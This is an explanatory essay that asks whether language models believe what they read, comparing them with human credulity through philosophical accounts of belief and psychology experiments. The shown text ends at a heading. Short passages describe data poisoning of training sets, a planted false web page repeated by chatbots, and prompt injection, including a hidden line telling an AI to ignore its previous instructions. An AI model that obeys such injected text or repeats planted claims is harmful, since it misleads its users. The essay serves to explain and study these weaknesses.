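# Do language models believe what they read? A comparison with human credulity online

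## How a language model reads, and what credulity means

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Language models generate the text in chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and in the AI summaries above Google's search results. These products often draw their answers from web pages, some of which are false. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest that never took place. He recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact.

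People describe such episodes by saying that the chatbot believed the page or fell for it. That description combines several separate questions. Did the model believe the page, the way a person comes to believe something by reading, or did it only pass the words along? Was it wrong to rely on the page when probably nothing else on the web dealt with the subject? Would a person with the same page and the same question have done any better? Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a library clerk who reads a caller an entry from a faulty almanac may sound fooled to the caller, yet have no opinion about the entry, and may have acted properly if the almanac is usually right.

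### Training and context

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, repeating this hundreds of times for a long answer. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers inside the program. If w stands for the weights and x₁, …, xₙ for the tokens so far, the model computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; w). A false web page can affect an answer only through the weights or through the tokens so far.

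Training changes the weights, w. A company collects an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and has the program predict it token by token. After each batch, a procedure measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the tokens that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) calls this in-weight learning. In *fine-tuning*, companies then train the model further on smaller, chosen collections, which also changes the weights. Once the model is in service, the weights normally stay the same.

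False text can enter a model through its training data. According to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), the computer scientist Florian Tramèr and his team spent $60 on web domains and filled them with images they chose, which then appeared in large data sets. They could also add sentences to Wikipedia entries that ended up in a model's training data. Tramèr worried about repetition, because an association grows stronger the more often it appears in the training data. At the time, his team had found no such attack outside their own experiments.

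The *context* is the text available to a model when it answers: the user's question, any instructions from the company that runs the product, the conversation so far, and any attached documents. The context doesn't change the model's weights, but the model can still pick up a new task from it, which researchers call *in-context learning*. In an example from Russin and colleagues, a model given a prompt that pairs "strawberry" with red and "banana" with yellow will often supply the right color for "plum". The effect lasts only as long as the context does. Each run of a model on one context is a separate *instance*, and a page that appears in one instance has no effect on the next unless something adds it to the context again.

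Retrieval adds text to a model's context without changing its weights. Many chatbots can send a query to a search engine, fetch pages and place their text in the context before the answer begins. Germain's page almost certainly arrived this way. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took twenty minutes* gave that explanation. This is a weak source, but the timing supports it, because companies do not retrain a large model overnight. The weights presumably still held nothing about hot-dog champions the day after he wrote the article. Without search, the model would have had no access to his ranking.

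So "what the model read" can mean text that changed its weights in training or text that is in its context now, and the same sentence can affect the model quite differently in each case. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a model, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same facts both ways and compared the results. One set of facts, taken from earlier research, described fictional celebrities. For the celebrities being tested, each sentence put the name before the description (Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", for example). The test gave the model a description and asked it to choose the right name from four. With the whole set in its context, the model answered nearly every question correctly. After simple fine-tuning on the set, it scored near zero, far worse than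 guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred another celebrity whose name had come last in the training sentences.

Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts were nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). When the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model draw inferences from the facts in context and added those inferences to the training text. Fine-tuning then performed about as well as context, and sometimes better. We therefore can't conclude that weights can hold a fact in only one direction. The result also needs care when applied to credulity, because the prompt in the context condition included an instruction to use the supplied documents. The high scores show that a model can work flexibly with a text in front of it, but not whether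 it takes that text to be true.

### The human counterparts and their limits

A model's training is most like a person's long-term learning, and its context is most like a document open on the desk. Psychologists made a similar distinction before language models existed. Russin and colleagues describe how people learn some things slowly, by trial and error, but can also infer a rule quickly from what they hold in *working memory*, the small amount of information they are attending to at the moment. Learning the violin may take 10,000 hours, but an expert violinist who picks up a mandolin for the first time can quickly work out how its strings are tuned. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) extends the comparison to the brain. It compares in-context learning to working memory, and weight updates to memory consolidation, the process that stores experience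 in long-term memory.

Some experimental evidence supports the comparison. People learn categories defined by a simple rule better when the examples come in blocks, one category after the other, and learn other categories better when the examples are shuffled. Russin and colleagues built a network that could learn both in its weights and from its context, and it showed the same two patterns. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because they had first trained the network on rule-governed tasks with blocked examples, and they attribute the advantage of blocking to that training.

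Models differ from human readers in a few ways that matter for credulity. A person who consults a document almost always remembers some of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, does not consciously think about it for several days, and then brings it up when a video about molluscs comes on. A model keeps nothing of what it read once the context is gone. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and place them in a new context, which makes the notes more like a diary than like Kai's memory.

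A model's context can also hold far more than working memory, which holds a handful of items. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that Google's Gemini models accepted up to two million tokens and that a user could put an entire book into the context. The desk is therefore the better image, although someone at a desk can see that a printout came from a website and a note came from the boss, while a model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. Companies insert markers to show which part came from whom and train their models to respect them, but the markers are themselves tokens in that sequence.

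The comparison between training and long-term human learning is even looser. A model trains on an enormous number of passages, each of which changes the weights slightly, and no step in the process corresponds to a person reading one page and deciding whether to believe it.

### Belief, credulity and gullibility

*Belief* is the attitude of taking something to be true. People can believe things they rarely think about, such as that they have heads. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. For example, "she thought there was beer in the fridge" helps explain why someone walked to the fridge. As a working definition, a belief guides what a person says, infers and does. Philosophers disagree about what more it requires. Some require a stored representation in the mind that plays the right role, as the Stanford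 Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, while others require only the right pattern of actual and potential behavior.

*Acceptance* is weaker than belief: it means using a claim as a premise for some purpose without necessarily believing it, as a lawyer does with a client's story. A chatbot that summarizes a page on request may only be accepting the page's claims.

Belief also comes in degrees, and a *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone equally willing to bet for or against a claim at even odds has a credence of 0.5 in it. A model's token probabilities are probabilities about what text comes next, not credences in what the text says. A model continuing a fairy tale about a talking wolf may give the word "wolf" a probability of 0.9, but that number doesn't measure any belief that wolves can talk.

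*Credulity* is readiness to believe what one is told or reads. It is not a fault in itself, because nearly everything anyone knows about distant countries or past centuries comes from other people. *Gullibility* is credulity that persists despite usable signs that the claim is false or the source untrustworthy. Germain's article carried one such sign, since he had ranked himself first, and he remarked that a visitor to his site might well suspect bias. The chatbots could use this sign only if the search step put it into the context. If the extract they received left out the author's name, a person reading the same extract would have lacked the clue too.

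*Epistemic vigilance* is the set of checks that separates a trusting reader from a gullible one. A vigilant reader checks whether a claim fits with what else they know and whether its source is competent and honest.

### Discernment and overall readiness to accept

Experiments on credulity usually count how many claims a reader accepts, where accepting a claim means only marking it as true. These counts make it easy to confuse *discernment*, the share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted, with overall readiness, the share of all claims accepted.

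| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 45 of 50 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| False claims accepted | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Discernment | 40 points | 40 points |
| Claims accepted in all | 70 | 40 |

The readers are equally good at telling true from false, yet A accepts 70 claims and B only 40. A wrongly accepts 25 claims and wrongly rejects 5, while B wrongly accepts 10 and wrongly rejects 20, so each makes 30 mistakes. They differ in which kind of mistake they make more often. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* describes a related trait in people. Given comparable evidence about someone's trustworthiness, some people readily rely on that person and others hold back, and this difference between individuals is fairly stable.

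Which reader makes fewer errors depends on how many of the claims they read are true. If their habits stay the same but 90 of the 100 claims are true, A errs 14 times and B 38 times, mostly because B rejects true claims. If 90 are false, as in a folder of junk mail, A errs 46 times and B 22. This matters when judging whether a chatbot was wrong to rely on a page, because a reader who accepts claims readily can do well on honestly written pages and still make many errors, with the same habits, when someone has planted false ones.

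It also affects how to interpret test results. A test containing only false claims would score A as 50 per cent credulous and B as 20 per cent, making B look like the better judge. A reader who rejected every claim would get a perfect score on that test despite having zero discernment.

### An early form of the charge

The accusation of gullibility reached the newspapers on November 2, 2023, when the Washington Post published Tatum Hunter's (2023) *Chatbots are so gullible, they’ll take directions from hackers*. At the end of December, Willison (2023) made the charge more generally in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*. He wrote that language models are gullible and "believe" what people tell them, first in the training data, then in the fine-tuning data, then in the prompt. The quotation marks around "believe" were his, but a year later he dropped them and wrote that "LLMs believe anything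 you tell them."

Willison saw a dilemma in this. Models need to go along with the material people supply, or they would be useless as tools. But a human assistant who believed everything they were told would not be much help either, and he suspected that this credulity was holding back *agents*, language models that can take actions such as browsing, buying or sending messages. His account of the dilemma seems right, but "anything" is a rough measure of how much models believe. Taken literally, it describes a reader with no discernment, who accepts all 50 of the true claims and all 50 of the false ones. Willison did not count how many of each models accept, and he was writing about the models of 2023 and 2024.

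Willison calls *prompt injection* a natural consequence of gullibility, though it involves following instructions rather than believing claims. He coined the term in September 2022 for text placed in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line that tells any AI system to ignore its previous instructions and do something else. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) calls an attack *indirect* prompt injection when it reaches the model through material other than the user's own prompt, and argues that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions.

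That is not obvious, because a claim is true or false and an instruction is neither. A model might repeat Germain's ranking while ignoring every instruction hidden in the page, or it might follow the hidden instructions and still give the correct answer about hot dogs. Willison's view is easier to defend if we consider the source of the text instead of its content. An injected instruction succeeds when the system treats a stranger's words as though they came from its user, and working out who wrote something is part of epistemic vigilance. A clerk who pays a forged invoice makes a similar mistake, but the clerk has a false belief about who is asking for the money, and it is an open question whether anything in the model corresponds to that belief.

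## Philosophical accounts of belief, applied to language models

Whether anything in a language model corresponds to a belief depends partly on what a belief is. Suppose a walker asks a chatbot whether the footbridge between two villages is open. Its search finds only one page about the bridge, which reports that it closed in March. The model learned nothing about the closure in training, and it answers that the bridge closed in March.

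Repeating a claim isn't enough for belief, because a photocopier can do that too. Philosophers have mainly explained belief in terms of a pattern of behavior, a successful interpretation of that behavior, or an internal state that produces it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that language models are like photocopiers in that they transmit information but can't create new content. They defend this idea against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before, but argue that it faces other difficulties. The dispute over language models remains open, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace it to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

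### Belief as a pattern of behavior

*Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. A person who believes a footbridge is closed will tend to say so when asked, take the road instead, and warn friends who plan to cross.

A model can easily satisfy a weak version of this. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or a similar one, when asked directly. The model would probably pass with the page in its context. It would give the same answer whether the walker asked if the bridge was open or if she could cross the river there.

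But a model could pass this test and then recommend a route over the bridge, so *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* uses multiple-choice questions to measure logical coherence as well as accuracy. Larger Claude models tended to do somewhat better on both measures, although Claude 1.2 broke the trend by outscoring every other model tested. These were early models, and the paper acknowledges that multiple-choice answers may miss much of what a model believes.

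*AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets a stricter requirement, that a dispositionalist must check whether a system's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. If the model believes the footbridge is closed, the closure should affect its behavior even when nobody asks about it. If the walker asks how long her trip will take, the model should give the time by road. If a friend is coming from the other village, it should suggest that he leave earlier. If she writes that she walked across the bridge this morning, it should reconsider its answer instead of repeating the page.

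A chatbot that only writes text has fewer ways to show such dispositions than a person does. *AI Wellbeing* discusses agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. These are simulated characters that run on a language model and keep a record of what they observe. One started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agents consider their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new. An agent like this could change its own route after reading about the bridge, and its record could still mention the closure after the page had left the context.

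The chatbot's dispositions last only while the page is in its context. That doesn't rule out belief, since a person can believe for five minutes that a meeting has moved to another room and then forget it.

### Shanahan and contact with the world

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London ties belief to the behavior of creatures that find things out by engaging with the world. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. He also wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Some readers concluded that he thought a chatbot was just a next-token predictor and so could not have beliefs.

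Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects this reductionist reading and wishes he had phrased such sentences more carefully. Following Wittgenstein's later philosophy, he asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word does not always suit a model, even when it would suit a person who said the same thing.

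Shanahan's willingness to speak of beliefs depends on the system. He finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to a bare model, because it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program. A chatbot does behave, and he thinks it natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks" you wrote a certain paper. But he would still add caveats, because a simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water and report back. He needs fewer caveats for systems that take in images, fewer still for systems that fetch web pages or run code, and fewest for systems that control a robot or an avatar.

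On this view, the footbridge chatbot is closer to having beliefs than a chatbot without search, because it can fetch web pages. How much closer is debatable, since it only read about the bridge. The same is true of a person who read that page at home, and we would readily say that this person believes the bridge is closed. But the person could also go and look at the bridge, and learned what bridges are partly by crossing them.

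Some philosophers deny that this difference matters. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that systems like ChatGPT are full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Critics object that models lack things such as a body or a link between words and the world. Cappelen and Dever reply that models either have the missing thing or do not need it. They often compare models with humans, whose abilities vary widely. For example, someone who has never been able to leave her bed can still have beliefs about bridges.

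This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a believer must be able to go and look, but it is less effective against Shanahan, who sets no such condition. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he also treats the matter as one of degree, in which we can legitimately speak of belief more literally as agents gain ways to consult the external world. On his view, we could more comfortably say that the chatbot had a belief if it looked for the council's closure notice or a current photograph, and changed its answer when it found people crossing.

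### Belief as the best interpretation of behavior

*Interpretationism* also starts from behavior, but holds that a system's beliefs and desires are those that best make sense of what it does. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) define a system as having certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) build a statistical test of belief from this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Daniel Dennett held a similar view, writing that anything whose behavior we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*).

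According to interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald explain it, people have beliefs and apples don't, because attributing beliefs to an apple does not help explain what it does. They argue that attributing beliefs does help explain what language models do, particularly when a model uses a new name to refer to something new. The view does not require consciousness or any particular internal state.

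To interpret the footbridge answer, we also need some idea of what the model wants. Goldstein and Lederman, as described in Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), propose that instances of a model generally want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals the prompt gives them. A model with those desires and a belief that the bridge is closed would tell the walker so and recommend the road. But a model that had no view about the bridge and only wanted to report its sources would give the same first answer.

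To tell whether a model believes the page or is only reporting it, an interpretationist would need cases where the two hypotheses predict different behavior. If the walker asks for the best route without mentioning the page, a model that believes the closure is real should send her by road, while one that is only reporting should say what it read and leave the decision to her. We would learn more if she offered to let it book a taxi she couldn't cancel, because a mistake would cost her money.

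The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to use this behavioral test without deciding whether it captures real belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that he defines a quasi-belief the way interpretationists define a belief, but offers the definition only as the meaning of a new term. Researchers can use the term to study what a model does with a false page, but it doesn't tell them whether a model and a person who act on that page have made the same kind of mistake, since the person has a belief and the model may have only a quasi-belief.

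*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the ordinary word more freely. It argues that the way people already talk about models gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to them, as long as we understand these states in undemanding terms. It advises more caution about consciousness. This reason is weak in the footbridge case, because people also say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, and everyday speech rarely distinguishes a chatbot that relied on a page from one that only repeated what it said.

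### Belief as an internal state

*Representationalism* is the view that a belief is a stored content that plays the right causal role in the mind. Beckmann and Butlin contrast it with interpretationism using the example of a user who tells a model something personal, which the model refers to later in the conversation. An interpretationist might conclude from the behavior alone that something in the model formed and used a belief. A representationalist might agree, but would also check whether a representation of that information inside the model contributed to the later answer.

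The model must have processed the page's words somehow to repeat them. A representationalist would ask whether it represented the closure as a fact and then used that fact, or only copied a sentence that looked like an answer. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, and conclude that the evidence for beliefs and desires is inconclusive.

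Training a language model to predict text does not rule out its having beliefs. One objection is that training rewards prediction whether or not the text is true, so a model has no reason to represent truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves that goal. Evolution favored humans who left descendants, yet humans keep track of what is true in some domains because doing so helps. Tracking truth may likewise help a model predict text, much of which people wrote to describe the world. Cappelen and Dever describe a related mistake, the "Just an X" fallacy, in which someone concludes from a low-level description of what a model computes that it cannot have beliefs. These replies do not show that any model has beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein admit.

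They recommend looking inside the model because the usual methods of measuring human belief work badly on it. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can ask her to choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, and they have no such access to a brain. They often use a *probe*, a simple classifier for inferring something from part of the model's internal activity, such as whether the model treats a sentence as true.

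Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

- *Accuracy*: the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: if it marks "the bridge is closed" as true, it should mark "the bridge is not closed" as false, and it should give rewordings of a sentence the same value.
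- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers to footbridges.
- *Use*: the model should draw on it, in the way one draws on a belief, to determine what to write.

Accuracy alone can mislead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein reexamined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that had scored well on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they tested the probes on negated versions of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence can mislead too, because properties other than truth, such as "most Westerners believe this", can also be coherent.

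Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and observing the effect. Marks and Tegmark altered the activity that seemed to mark a statement as true or false, then checked whether the model became worse at judging the statement. For the footbridge, a representationalist would first use settled facts to find such a representation, then check how it marked the closure with the page in the context. If it marked the closure as true, the researcher would switch the mark to false and ask for a route. If the model used the mark, it should then send the walker over the bridge. If it still sent her by road, the mark probably did not guide its advice.

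The accuracy condition applies to the representation as a whole, not to each belief. A model that has learned to track truth in general can therefore meet the condition and still be wrong about a particular claim, so the condition doesn't exclude the cases that matter for credulity, in which the page is false. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since whoever controls a model's evidence could trick it into terrible beliefs that were still reasonable. They chose truth because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed.

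Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily from its context. We expect people's beliefs to be fairly stable over time, but Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models' beliefs should be too. If stability were required, a belief that lasted for only one conversation might not count.

A more radical objection is that the chatbot's words don't mean anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if their producer has the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. This won't persuade anyone who already attributes intentions to models, as Cappelen and Dever do. The paper also allows that, even if its argument succeeds, people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what models write. The walker could still learn from the chatbot that the bridge is closed, just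 as she could from a photocopied notice.

### Degrees of belief

A sensible reader of a single page would probably end up with something between certainty and disbelief. Suppose she thinks 5 per cent of such bridges are closed at any given time. She expects to find a page reporting a closure 90 per cent of the time if the bridge really is closed, and 2 per cent of the time if it is open, perhaps because of an old notice. The standard rule for updating credences then gives

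P(closed | page) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70.

She has learned that a page reports the closure, which is weaker than learning that the bridge is closed. If the site were less reliable, the 2 per cent would be higher and her credence lower.

Researchers often attribute credences to models as well. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what these attributions mean, whether they could be true, and whether current methods can establish them.

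Keeling and Street first argue that researchers mean it literally when they call a model confident. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and science, not only in which word comes next, so "the model is 75 per cent confident" is not just shorthand for a token probability. Keeling and Street also point out that many of these researchers care about what is going on inside the model, not only whether its numbers are useful. They want to build honest models, and worry that a model might merely imitate a person with well-judged confidence. That worry makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own to report.

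Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of belief. Credences might explain how a model navigates an environment described in text, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, but this doesn't show that the model has credences. In principle, a probe could be detecting what the model wants to be true, if that tended to match what is true. Even a belief-like representation might only separate true from false, with no degrees in between.

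The third claim is that even if models have credences, existing methods may not measure them accurately. In the footbridge case, a researcher could ask the model how confident it is that the bridge is closed. She could ask "Is the bridge closed?" a hundred times and count the answers. Or she could give it the statement followed by "True or False?" and read off the probability of "True".

A single report is unreliable because the software picks each token partly by chance, so the same model might write 90 per cent now and 70 per cent on the next run. Asking many times helps, but the counts also depend on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens. The model gives each possible token k a score xₖ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

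pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and "yes" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "yes" 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent and at 2 it is 62 per cent, although neither the model nor the page has changed. Keeling and Street suggest a natural solution, which is to use the temperature from training, typically 1, and to sample from all the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Even then, they argue, nobody has explained why the model's credences should reliably show up in its answers.

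The probability of "True" is still only the probability of a word. If the page in the context uses the word "true" several times, the repetition could raise that probability without making the closure any more credible.

This makes individual numbers less trustworthy, but measurement is still useful. People also report their confidence imprecisely, and psychologists usually compare several measures. The model's figures would be harder to dismiss as a side effect of sampling if they stayed similar under different wordings, fell when the model learned that the page was three years old, and made it less willing to book the taxi as they fell.

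### Acceptance and pretence

The walker with a credence of 0.7 may still plan her day around the closure, because a needless detour is less trouble than arriving at a locked gate. This is acceptance, which can produce much of the same behavior as belief, so the two are hard to tell apart from a single answer.

Belief and acceptance differ in what counts as a mistake. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that belief is a distinct kind of state because its standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective. An accepted premise can be false and still serve its purpose. For example, a page might wrongly say that a bridge closed in March. A chatbot can correctly include that claim when a walker asks it to summarize the page, but it would be wrong to tell her the bridge is closed when she asks whether she can cross.

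Many chatbots are instructed to answer from the documents supplied to them. A model that repeats a page's false report of a closure may therefore be accepting the page because the company told it to. To find out whether it also believes the page, we could check whether it relies on the claim in other tasks. A lawyer who accepts a client's story only for the purposes of a trial would not rely on it when deciding whether to lend the client money. A model that only accepts the closure should likewise stop relying on it when the task changes, for example when the walker asks it to set the page aside and say what it really thinks.

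A weakness of this test is that the model has no other information about the bridge, so it might say it doesn't know even if it had just been relying on the page completely. The request to set the page aside may itself work as an instruction to stop using it. Asking the model to weigh the page against a second, conflicting page avoids this problem, because the model then has to consider how reliable each one is.

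In *pretence*, a claim can guide a long stretch of text and many inferences without the writer or the reader believing it. If the walker asks for a short story in which the bridge is closed, the characters will take the road and complain about the detour. Counting only how often the closure affected the output would make the story look like strong evidence of belief.

Some people suspect that everything a model writes is pretence. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) helps explain why. The people who wrote the training text had many incompatible beliefs, and a model learns to continue text in ways that reflect any of them. It uses clues in the context about who is writing, so its continuation may reflect a hypothetical author's beliefs without the model sharing them. On this view, the footbridge page makes the model write like someone who believed the closure was real.

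The objection is harder to sustain if pretending and answering normally differ inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish *roles*, which are shallow, from *personas*, which are stable characters with coherent beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant that users normally meet is a persona. Beckmann and Butlin report that Sturgeon and colleagues got models to play historical figures convincingly and found that the models' internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. Berczi and Kim found that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which they had induced the character more deeply does not. So a model that is pretending seems to keep the separate commitments that produce its usual behavior.

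However, Beckmann and Butlin also cite 2026 work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the internal marker of true and false depended on the persona. If so, the assistant's sense of what is true could belong to a character. But this would not make the footbridge answer pretence. An actor who pretends that a bridge is closed has another view about the bridge, or at least knows that she is pretending. We would need evidence of something similar in the chatbot to call its answer pretence.

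These distinctions matter for text in the context because a user can put almost anything there, including a news report, a customer complaint, a chapter of a novel, or a false statement for the model to correct. A test that counts how often a model repeats false claims will exaggerate its credulity unless the task makes clear that the user wants to know what is true.

### Who would the believer be?

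If there is a belief about the footbridge, something must have it. Philosophers have discussed candidates that differ in how long the belief could last.

| Candidate | What it is | How long it could believe the page |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The design and the weights | Not at all, since the page never changes them |
| Hardware | A machine running the model | While that machine handles the conversation |
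| Instance | The model as it runs on one conversation | Until the conversation ends or another model takes over |
| Thread | The conversation's successive instances | Until the conversation ends |
| Instance-persona | The part of an instance in which one persona is active | Until the persona changes or the conversation ends |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona | Only in conversations that contain the page |

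The model itself is a poor candidate for the believer here. The same weights run thousands of other conversations that don't include the page, and in those the chatbot would say it knows nothing about the bridge. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers adds that a model is an abstract object and behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character. The weights are a better candidate when the model learned a claim in training. Researchers can then study how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge, which they call *belief depth*.

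Treating the hardware as the believer works no better. One machine often serves many conversations at once, and successive parts of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, so the walker would be talking to several believers without noticing.

This leaves the instance as the most natural believer, unless the continuity of a conversation is an illusion, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks. As Beckmann and Butlin describe his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that connection is too weak for a lasting mind. In contrast, Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the characters a model simulates could be continuous entities with their own mental states.

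Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch by describing how models work. A model computes internal information about each token and can use it when processing later tokens, through a mechanism called *attention*. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. These links can carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model wrote any of the line, and guided the words that led up to the rhyme.

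In the footbridge example, when the walker asks about her travel time ten messages later, the model can draw on internal information it formed while reading the page. If the product switches to a different model mid-conversation, the new model has to reread the whole transcript and form its own. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two successive minds. The new model would probably reach the same conclusion about the bridge, since it can still read the page, but on their view it would be a second mind reading the page rather than the first one remembering it. Chalmers instead prefers the *thread*, the chain of instances that successively take over the conversation.

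A model's persona can change within one conversation, which complicates the question of what the model believes. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues gradually led a model away from its usual assistant persona until it claimed to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin then edited the model's stored information about its own earlier replies and asked it ten times who it was. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. They argue that when the persona changes, one believer may literally replace another.

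Most people think Phineas Gage was still the same person after an iron rod passed through his brain and changed his personality, which suggests that a model could also remain the same model after its character changes. Beckmann and Butlin treat the question as unresolved. It matters more for a model's values than for its beliefs about the footbridge, because a model that had started to claim consciousness could presumably still tell the walker to take the road.

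The remaining option in the table, the model-persona, treats the assistant as one mind across all its conversations. In the walker's conversation this mind would believe the bridge is closed, and in the next it would have no view about it. That is a strange kind of believer, so the instance is a simpler choice for what a model reads in its context. Treating the instance as the believer also means that if ten thousand people ask about the bridge, ten thousand believers may read the same page, and a walker who writes back that she has just crossed the bridge corrects only one of them.

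## Laboratory experiments on whether people believe what they read

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can believe what it reads, but people clearly can, so psychologists have asked when a person's belief begins. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) argue that people believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes extra work. On this view, someone who reads that soft cheese will lure an armadillo out of a thicket initially believes it, although she seems to understand the sentence first and make up her mind afterwards.

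If they are right, people start out about as ready to believe what they read as Willison says language models are, and only the checking they do afterwards protects them. Experimenters have tested this idea mainly by interrupting people before they can finish checking.

### Two accounts of how a belief begins

Gilbert and colleagues take the rival accounts from the seventeenth-century philosophers René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza. On the *Cartesian* account, a reader first understands a claim without taking a view on it, then assesses it and believes or disbelieves it. On the *Spinozan* account, understanding a claim includes believing it. The reader can later assess the claim and stop believing it if it fails, but that takes a further step.

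They explain the difference with a library that holds millions of books, only a few of them fiction. A Cartesian librarian reads each new book and tags it red if it is fiction and blue if it is not, so an untagged book is one he hasn't read yet. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves him a lot of work, but a new novel he hasn't read yet looks exactly like a work of fact.

Given enough time, both librarians sort every book correctly, so the finished shelves wouldn't show which system each one used. We could find out by interrupting them before they had sorted a new novel and asking what it was. The Cartesian librarian would say he didn't know, and the Spinozan one would say it was nonfiction. Similarly, if the Spinozan account is right, interrupting a reader should make her mistake false claims for true ones but not the reverse. The Cartesian account predicts that an interruption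 will affect true and false claims alike.

### Experiments with interrupted readers

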